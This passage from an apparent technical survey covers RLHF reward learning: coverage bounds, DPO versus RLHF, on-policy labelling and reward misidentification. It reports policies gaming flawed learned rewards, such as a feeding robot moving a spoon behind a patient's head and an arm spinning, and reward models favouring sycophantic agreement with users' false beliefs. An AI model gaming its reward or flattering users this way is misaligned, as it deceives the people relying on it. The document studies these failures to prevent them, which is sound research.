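Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how poor coverage affects a policy that trusts the learned reward. They assume a linear reward on $d$ fixed features and study the usual fit to the labels, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. Its error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ when measured as

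$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights. This is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the labelled pairs. For any other gap $v$, the error can be up to $u(v)$ times as large.

The learned reward can converge on the labelled pairs while a greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring output, still performs poorly. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-output problem in which the greedy policy's expected shortfall never drops below 0.1, however many comparisons are available.

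This can happen with only three outputs. Output A is worth 1 point, and B and C are worth 0. Annotators compare A with B thousands of times, but compare A with C only once. The one annotator who compares A with C has a 27% chance of picking C. If that happens, the best-fitting score for C is as high above A as the model allows, and the greedy policy produces C every time. The expected loss is 0.27 points, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The average error over labelled pairs is still very low, because the pair with the large error is only one among thousands.

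The remedy is to be pessimistic, judging each policy by the lowest value that any plausible reward would give it. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature list of a policy's outputs and $\phi_0$ a fixed reference point, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - \phi_0)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f_n\, u(\bar\phi_\pi - \phi_0)$$

where $f_n$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The first term is the ordinary estimate and the second a deduction for uncertainty. In the three-output case, a single win for C is compatible, at the 5% level, with a true score 2.9 points below A's. The deduction for C is therefore large, the deduction for A is small, and the policy chooses A.

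Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}\; u(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - \phi_0)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The last factor is a coverage coefficient, and the only policy it involves is the best one. The data don't need to cover all the bad outputs a policy might produce, because pessimism keeps the policy away from them. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given coefficient.

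The reference point is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies within a pair, so without a reference point the uncertainty about either output's reward could be unlimited. Subtracting the second output's features from both limits that uncertainty to at most 1. The suggested rule of thumb is to use the most common feature list in the data as the reference point.

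None of this applies exactly to a large reward model, whose features change during training. Practitioners have to approximate the uncertainty, for instance by measuring how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Zhu and colleagues also see their theory as justifying the KL penalty. But the penalty is a rough substitute for pessimism, because it applies to any departure from the reference policy, including departures that the labels cover well.

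### Direct preference optimisation

The derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so any policy is the optimal policy for some reward. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

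$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. This makes the method practical, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them 1%. A policy that gives the preferred output 2% and the rejected one 0.5% has the same loss as a policy that gives them 0.2% and 0.05%. The second policy gives other outputs 2.25 percentage points more probability than the first, and the pair's loss doesn't affect which outputs receive it.

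### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this weakness as a difference between DPO and RLHF. In its comparison, both methods learn from the same fixed set of labels. RLHF is "online" only because it samples outputs from the current policy during training, scores them with the learned reward, and uses them to measure the KL divergence.

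They define coverage by how much more often a policy can produce an output than the reference policy does. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

for every policy, prompt and output. A policy could put all its probability on a single output, so the reference policy must give every output a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

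Their counterexample for DPO has three outputs, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose it gives each of those a probability of 50%, people like them equally, and $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal policy then has the same probabilities as the reference policy. If the reward implied by the DPO policy is too low by just 0.01 for both outputs, their probabilities fall to $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2% each, which leaves 9.5% for the third output. The difference between the implied rewards of the first two outputs is still correct, so the DPO loss is still at its minimum. But the reference policy gives the third output zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite, and the third output's reward could be anything.

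Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, and prove that global coverage is also sufficient. Local coverage is enough for RLHF if the learned reward is bounded, say between $-R$ and $R$. The optimal policy then multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so an output with zero probability stays at zero, and its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$. Bounding the reward is a fairly mild assumption, since clipping or normalising reward scores is standard practice. The failure of DPO is a worst case, because the theorem shows that some policy with an accurate implied reward behaves badly, but not that training will usually find it.

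The constants are too large to take literally for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less. Global coverage therefore needs a $C$ of at least about $10^{470}$. The local constant is hardly smaller if every nearby policy counts, because a policy that gives this answer a 1% chance can be only about 11 nats from the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially, but assume it is reasonably small.

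The exact RLHF solution is much more constrained than this worst case, because it can't make any output more than $e^{2R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. With $R = 1$, that factor is 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 490 million at $\beta = 0.1$, so weakening the KL penalty quickly removes most of the protection.

Their experiments give some idea of how much the sampling matters. They added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples from the policy without new labels, and called the result hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's outputs to the comparison summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at 49 against 69. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so the missing penalty doesn't explain all of DPO's disadvantage.

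### Shared features can cover unseen outputs

A coverage condition on every output is stricter than necessary when outputs share features. Song and colleagues give an example with three outputs whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where people have compared only the first two. Their printed reward weights, (10, 1), make the third output the worst, so they seem to have reversed the weights. With weights (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The gap between the first and third outputs is twice the gap between the first and second, so the comparisons determine the third output's score even though nobody has compared it. The standard error of the larger gap is also twice that of the smaller one.

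This can explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected output. If the best output is missing from the data and its features indicate that it is good, both labelled outputs should lose probability to it. In a simulation with 100 outputs described by 16 features, Song and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from only half of the outputs. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best output, which was in the other half. When they repeated the DPO test with 500 outputs that shared no features, DPO again moved probability to unseen outputs, but it had no information about which of them were good.

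Whether a drop in both probabilities is healthy therefore depends on which outputs gain probability. A practitioner can't tell from the DPO loss alone, but can check by sampling from the trained policy and asking people to judge the results.

### Collecting labels on-policy

A more direct way to improve coverage is to collect on-policy data, which are comparisons of outputs from the current version of the policy. Lambert notes that people also use the term loosely for preference data from an earlier checkpoint or another model in the same family. Human labelling is too slow to meet the strict definition. A smaller contract of about $500,000 might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and vendors schedule annotators weeks or months ahead. A team whose model isn't improving may therefore have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a version it no longer trusts.

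Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why several rounds can be much better than one. They again use linear features and study a simple form of on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of outputs, an oracle labels them by the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, keeping the original reference policy in the loss. Their coverage coefficient is the smallest $C$ such that, in every feature direction, the target policy's outputs vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's.

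In the first round, $C$ may be large. If the batch is big enough, the fitted policy still ends up closer to the target, so its samples have a smaller $C$ and the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the limit set by sampling noise in a single batch. A learner that keeps sampling from the original policy needs more samples to reach any given precision, because its coverage stays poor.

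If $R$ bounds how far the target's weights can be from the starting policy's, then reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ labels offline,} \qquad \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\, C\right) \text{ per round for } \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon} \text{ rounds on-policy}$$

If $C = 20{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and we ignore constants, the offline learner needs about 2 million labels, while the on-policy learner needs batches of 20,000 for between four and five rounds, or about 92,000 in total. The real constants are large and depend on the number of features, so these figures illustrate the scaling but don't estimate how many labels would be needed in practice. The offline figure is also for a worst case that Kim and colleagues constructed.

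They suggest the batches needn't be the same size. If coverage improves fast enough, the best schedule starts with a large batch while coverage is poor, then uses smaller ones, and ends with a large one for precision.

Their experiments fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of fresh samples. On chat prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before DPO. One, two and three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On summarisation, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while performance with five passes over the first round's data plateaued early and then declined somewhat. But the on-policy runs in that test also trained on five times as many distinct labelled pairs. A better control would have been to train on five equally large batches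 drawn from the initial policy.

An existing reward model supplied the labels in both experiments. New labels from a fixed reward model help a policy learn that model's preferences more accurately. They add no human judgements, so they can't improve the coverage of the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the reward model wrongly favours long answers, every new batch of labels will contain the same mistake.

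Repeated rounds can also count the same reward more than once. REBEL, a related method that fits the policy to differences in reward, replaces its reference policy with the latest policy after each round. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the better one's share of their combined probability rises to 73% after one round, 95% after three and 99.3% after five. Kim and colleagues found that REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A version that subtracts the reward already built into the policy reached 44.1% in round five. These differences in win rate are small, but the calculation alone is a good reason to correct for earlier rounds.

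### Reward shift and clipped penalties

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that doesn't need linear rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied its training data. The error in its estimate of the policy's average reward is then at most

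$$\epsilon \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})} = \epsilon \sqrt{\,\sum_{x,y} \frac{D_\pi(x,y)^2}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}}$$

where $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and outputs under the new policy. The square root is another coverage coefficient, and it is 1 when the two distributions are the same.

For the odd output in the first section, which optimisation raised from 1% to 60%, the coefficient is $\sqrt{0.6^2/0.01 + 0.4^2/0.99}$, or about 6. A reward model with an average error of 0.1 on its training distribution could thus overestimate the policy's reward by as much as 0.6. This happens if the model overrates the odd output by a full point and is exactly right on everything else, since its error is then 0.1 in training and 0.6 under the new policy.

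Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 20% of the prompts in use. The prompt factor is then $\sqrt{0.2^2/0.01 + 0.8^2/0.99}$, or about 2.2. With a policy factor of 6, the bound allows errors up to about 13 times the training error. The bound may be loose, and nobody can measure $\epsilon$ directly because that would require the true reward. The split is still useful because a shift in prompts and a shift in the policy need different remedies.

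Their analysis also covers the KL penalty, which training estimates from $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ on sampled outputs. Implementations often clip this value to $[-\tau, \tau]$ so that a few extreme samples don't dominate the estimate. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, and more data won't undo the change. In the example, the log ratio for the odd output is $\log 60$, or 4.1, and the true KL divergence is 2.1 nats. With $\tau = 2$, the clipped estimate is only 0.84 nats. Clipping most affects the outputs that the policy has made much more likely, which are also the outputs where poor coverage is most dangerous.

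They recommend choosing $\tau$ from the data, so that the clipped share falls as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, four outputs each and 95% confidence, their rule clips roughly the most extreme 4% of log ratios. The rule balances noise against bias in estimating the objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near the labelled data.

### What fresh labels miss

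Fresh labels help most when the policy has started to exploit a mistake in the learned reward, because the outputs that exploit it then appear in the comparisons. In the correctness and length example, one comparison between an ordinary answer and the long, less correct one gives as much information about the gap between them as 161 comparisons from the 90–10 mixture.

However, the pair has to include the ordinary answer. If the policy has already learned to write only long answers, two samples from it will both be long, and the label will provide little evidence about whether length is good. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the target policy's outputs vary in every feature direction. Where that assumption is doubtful, comparing a new output with one from an earlier policy is probably more informative. Chen and colleagues describe a recent method that draws one output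 from the current policy and one from the previous policy.

Collecting new outputs on the old prompts doesn't fix a shortage of rare prompts. In the drug-dose example, on-policy labelling could bring the policy factor down to 1 and leave the prompt factor at 2.2. If 1% of labelled prompts concern doses, a new batch of 5,000 comparisons will include about 50 of them. Reaching 1,000 that way would take 100,000 comparisons, and selecting dose prompts deliberately would take far fewer.

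On-policy sampling is also unlikely to find a good answer that the policy almost never gives. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance, a batch of 1,000 pairs will contain it about 0.2% of the time. This is why Kim and colleagues need a large enough first batch. Later rounds improve on what the first one found, so they can do little if it contained almost no sign of the better answer.

One response is to make the policy explore. Value-Incentivised Preference Optimisation (VPO) adds a term to the usual loss based on how much a policy could gain if the learned reward were correct. When people can label new outputs, VPO favours rewards under which the possible gain is large. The policy then tries outputs that those rewards score highly, and the new labels confirm or correct the scores. With a fixed dataset, VPO reverses the sign of the term and favours rewards under which the possible gain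 is smaller, a form of pessimism that needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. Adding a constant to every score would change the estimated gain but not how well the reward fits the preference data, so VPO measures gains relative to a fixed calibration policy.

For linear rewards, VPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds of exploration grows only as $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. But the bound includes a factor of $e^{2r+r/\beta}$, where $r$ limits the size of the reward weights. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 160,000, so the guarantee is weak for a realistic number of rounds.

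Another response is to choose informative comparisons directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pairs with the largest $u(v)$. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of outputs designed to limit the largest uncertainty. In the linear setting Kim and colleagues study, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. The last row of the earlier table is a small example of such a design, with $u^2$ equal to 2 for both kinds of pair. For a language model, the method would have to search the possible answers to every prompt for informative ones, and it would need features that already distinguish good answers from bad.

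## Rewards that fit the labels for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict people's choices well by tracking something they don't care about, as in the earlier example where a reward for length fitted the labels. Tien, He and colleagues call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). A misidentified reward has low error on held-out preferences, but a policy that optimises it scores poorly on the true reward.

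Two other faults are easy to confuse with reward misidentification. An overfitted reward model has picked up quirks of its training pairs, so its accuracy falls on new pairs of the same kind, whereas a misidentified reward stays accurate on them. Policy training can also fail with a sound reward, if the algorithm never finds the behaviour that the reward scores highest. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues train a second policy directly on the true reward and score both policies with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward behaves worse but gets the higher score, the fault is in the learned reward, and better policy training would probably make the behaviour worse.

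A simulated running robot shows why the check is needed. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 1,237 points of true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447. The learned reward also ranked the better policy higher, at 816 to 191, so the failure was mainly in policy training. With the smallest dataset, the learned reward ranked the worse policy higher, at 1,608 to 1,101, so the reward itself was misidentified.

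### Three robot tasks

The main experiments of Tien and colleagues used three other simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which supplied the labels in place of people. The researchers took a policy trained on that reward, replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. Labelling every possible pair gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a small neural network to these with the Bradley–Terry loss and trained a new policy on its scores for a million steps. The results are averages over three training runs:

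| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all 52,326. In the other two tasks, success never rose above 10%.

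The test accuracies are less impressive than they seem, because an expert's run and a mostly random one differ in almost every respect, so many features distinguish them. The test pairs also came from the same mixture of runs as the training pairs.

The clearest error is in the feeding task. Let $x$ be the spoon's position on a line through the patient's head, with the mouth at 0 and positions in front of the face negative. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, so it contains the term $-|x|$. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, where $-|x|$ equals $x$, so a reward of $x$ ranks those runs correctly. Behind the mouth, at $x = 20$, the true term is −20 but the learned one is +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

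In Reacher, runs with a fast-turning arm happened to have slightly higher rewards, and the reward model gave angular velocity a small positive weight. That weight hardly changed the predicted rewards for the recorded runs. But the policy could spin the arm far faster than in any of those runs, which made the velocity term large enough to outweigh everything else. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it, even though the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a reaching one in the test pairs.

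### Changing one factor at a time

Tien and colleagues then varied the setup to see what made misidentification more likely. They first tried removing distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors, including the joint angles and velocities, and performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed them. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Choosing inputs carefully can therefore remove only some of these errors.

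Using a larger reward model did not reliably help either. Performance rose steadily with model size only in Feeding, and only with the full dataset. In Reacher, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest model. With 780 pairs, larger models tended to have both worse performance and lower validation accuracy, so this was ordinary overfitting.

The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that is zero between rewards that are equivalent for policy training. On the kind of states in the labelled data, a network with three layers of 256 units learned a reward slightly closer to the true one than the standard network with layers of 128 and 64 did (0.210 against 0.233). But on the states that trained policies visited, the larger network's reward was further from the true one (0.707 against 0.598).

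The third factor was label noise, which took four forms. One simulated annotator sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, a second gave less weight to the earlier part of each run, a third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Reward models trained with the first or third annotator were at least as accurate as those trained on perfect labels. In one comparison, models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

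This harm is larger than expected from the earlier arithmetic for flipped labels, which assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair. By that arithmetic, the random chooser, which mislabelled 2.7 to 2.9% of pairs, should leave each label worth about 89% of a clean one. But an annotator of this kind errs mostly on close pairs, which may be the ones that separate a relevant feature from its stand-in. The skipper made no mistakes, so its damage must have come from the missing comparisons between bad runs. Noise also did more harm when distractors were present. In Feeding, it raised the estimated KL divergence between the labelled data and the policy's behaviour from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

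Next, the researchers hid information that the true reward depends on. In Feeding, they removed the inputs that describe where the food is. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With full information it succeeded 97% of the time, far above the 60% in the main experiment, so results in this task seem to depend heavily on the details of the setup. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy did not need to see the food as long as its reward took the food into account. The learned reward was far from the true one even on the labelled data (a distance of 0.684, against 0.165 with full information), so this fault, unlike the others, was visible before any policy training.

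In the Itch Scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors still didn't produce a policy that could scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs included all the measurements needed to determine this. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input by hand, "scratched", which recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the model learns simple patterns in a few variables before it learns a condition that combines many.

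They also tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first penalized the policy for leaving the labelled data, with the penalty estimated by a fixed classifier trained to distinguish labelled states from the policy's. The policy learned to exploit the classifier too. Language-model training calculates its KL penalty from the probabilities of two known policies, so this failure doesn't directly apply there. The second remedy was on-policy labelling. Over 50 rounds, the researchers sampled ten new runs, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and updated the reward model, but success stayed low. This result is discouraging for the approach in the previous section, but the test was preliminary, and each round only fine-tuned a reward model that had already gone wrong.

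### Calm water as a false goal

In offline preference learning, all the outputs are recorded before training, so the learner can't produce new ones to compare. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks in which misidentification, which they call reward confusion, is likely. In three of them, the agent must reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, but a policy that optimises for calm water can stop anywhere without reaching the goal.

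Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs. It picks the unranked run whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, then asks the annotator to compare it with runs on the list until its place is clear. With 64 runs already ranked, this takes about six comparisons and yields up to 64 labelled pairs, because a run that beats another is assumed to beat everything below it. This inference requires that preferences don't form cycles, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to noise.

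On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five training runs was 8.7 with ordinary preference learning and 17.7 with IMPEC, and the standard deviations were 12.8 and 2.0. Returns varied widely with ordinary training because it found the real goal in some runs and the false one in others, since the labels fit both. The evidence that IMPEC helps is fairly weak, with p-values of up to 0.1, and IMPEC made little difference on two of the six tasks.

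### Surface cues in language-model rewards

For language models, the usual stand-ins are surface cues such as length, lists and a confident tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public Skywork dataset, and compared each cue's strength in the training labels with its effect on the reward.

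Answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers made counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one attribute. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to take it out again, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. For three of the cues, the figures are:

| Cue | Labels favouring the answer with the cue, when answers differ on it | Reward models favouring it in counterfactual pairs | People favouring it in counterfactual pairs |
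|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | about the same as the models |
| Length | 56–63% | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The label figures for lists and jargon come from 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. The range for length covers several open datasets and comes from earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

The two figures in the first row, 65.5% for the labels and 89.5% for the model, measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the model amplified the tendency in the labels. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly that bonus would score the list higher in every pair where nothing else differed. People also liked the lists about as often, so there may be no error here.

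Jargon is better evidence. In ordinary data, annotators slightly favoured answers with technical language, which probably comes with expertise. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people rejected the one with more of it about four times in five, while the reward models chose it nearly half the time. Across all five cues, the correlation between the cue and the preferred answer on the counterfactual pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Comparing people and models on the same pairs is also a practical way to test where a bias comes from. If people also choose the answer with the cue, the reward model has learned what they like, whether or not they ought to like it. If they don't, the model has inferred a preference from the labels that people don't have.

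Some of these errors persist in newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from Skywork-Reward-V2. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. On school mathematics, an old model favoured long correct answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised long correct answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong one. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

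### Flattery and the annotators' own bias

Flattery is harder to classify, because people sometimes do prefer answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this preference enters the reward. They compare answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the average reward gap between the two groups equals the average log-odds of preferring the endorsement.

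That average can favour correction even when most labels favour endorsement, if annotators object strongly enough to the worst endorsing answers. Suppose annotators compare ten endorsing answers with the same correction. They choose nine of them 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41) and the tenth, which is dangerous, 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.6). Annotators choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward is higher for correction on average.

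In practice, reward models often favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer and used public reward models to score 128 responses to each, 64 that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

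### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data, a remedy called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. The new pairs break the link between the cue and quality, because the answer with the cue is now the worse one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each cue. The changes, in percentage points, were:

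| Cue | How often the model favours the cue | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the gains for vagueness and jargon are statistically significant. The reward models had favoured lists and flattery no more often than people did, so it was a mistake to push the models further away from them.

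The design of the pairs probably encourages overcorrection. In the earlier example, correctness is the quality, length is the cue, and the original labels require their weights to add up to 1. In the synthetic pairs, the better answer lacks the cue. Careful annotators would choose that answer 73% of the time, but the synthetic labels always mark it as better. If training stops when the model predicts 95%, the quality weight minus the cue weight must be 2.94, so the weights are 1.97 and −0.97. The model then penalises the cue nearly as heavily as it should reward quality. Real judgements on a sample of the new pairs, or pairs with the cue added to both answers, should reduce this effect.

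Rewriting can also introduce a new cue. GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected answers in the synthetic pairs, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style. This can't explain the gains in the table, since both answers in each test pair were rewrites, but it might matter elsewhere. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method that edits a reward model's internal representation, includes a separate term for changes that all rewrites share, to separate them from the attribute under study.

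Reweighting the existing pairs avoids synthetic text. For each training pair, Wang and colleagues estimate how increasing its weight would change the model's loss on each part of RM-Bench. To do this, they sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model and check whether copies that do better on the pair also do better on the benchmark. They then solve for weights that should lower the loss on hard questions, where style favours the wrong answer, and raise the loss on easy ones, where style favours the right answer.

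Retraining a 9-billion-parameter model with these weights raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions and lowered it from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. On questions where both answers had the same style, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but got no better at recognising correct answers. This is still useful because a policy can add style to a wrong answer much more easily than it can find a right one.

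### Someone has to name the cue

Counterfactual augmentation works only on attributes that someone has thought of. Nobody would have written pairs about signed distance for the feeding robot before seeing the spoon go behind the patient's head. Reweighting has the same limitation even though its target is a set of benchmark scores, because RM-Bench's designers had already chosen to vary length and formatting.

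Methods that edit the reward model have the same limitation. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress fewer than 2% of a model's neurons, chosen because they correlate with biases defined in advance. Fein and colleagues find the direction in a model's activations that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and remove it. This worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, but failed for flattery, because removing the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users also made it agree less with users who were right.

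Automated searches can find such cues, but a person still has to decide which ones are faults. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers and tests the explanations on altered versions of the answers. It found six candidate biases in one reward model. Fine-tuning on data built to counter the biases it found improved results on two tests of susceptibility to such cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark RewardBench 2 without a predefined list of cues and identified length, formatting and the language of refusal as cues. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were an extremely strong sign of the preferred answer, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

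### When removing one cue strengthens another

Correcting for a named cue may also shift the problem to another cue that nobody is monitoring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a penalty on length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had left both accuracy and confidence at their starting levels. The researchers conclude that optimisation had moved from length to confidence. However, hedging adds words, so the length penalty may have discouraged it directly.

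Standard checks can miss this kind of failure. One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts on AlpacaEval, reward correlated negatively with length in four of the five corrected models, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than the original bias.

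Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the benchmark and the reward model the same and changes only the reference policy, which is enough to change what optimisation produces. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with the evidence needed to tell the two outcomes apart. They recommend optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of the outputs, although a bias outside that list could still have grown.

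## What the model assumes where labels are silent

A learner's inductive bias is whatever determines which reward function it learns among the many that fit the same labels. In the previous section, this bias led to rewards for length and for calm water. But every reward model needs an inductive bias, because it has to score every output and comparisons always leave some scores undetermined.

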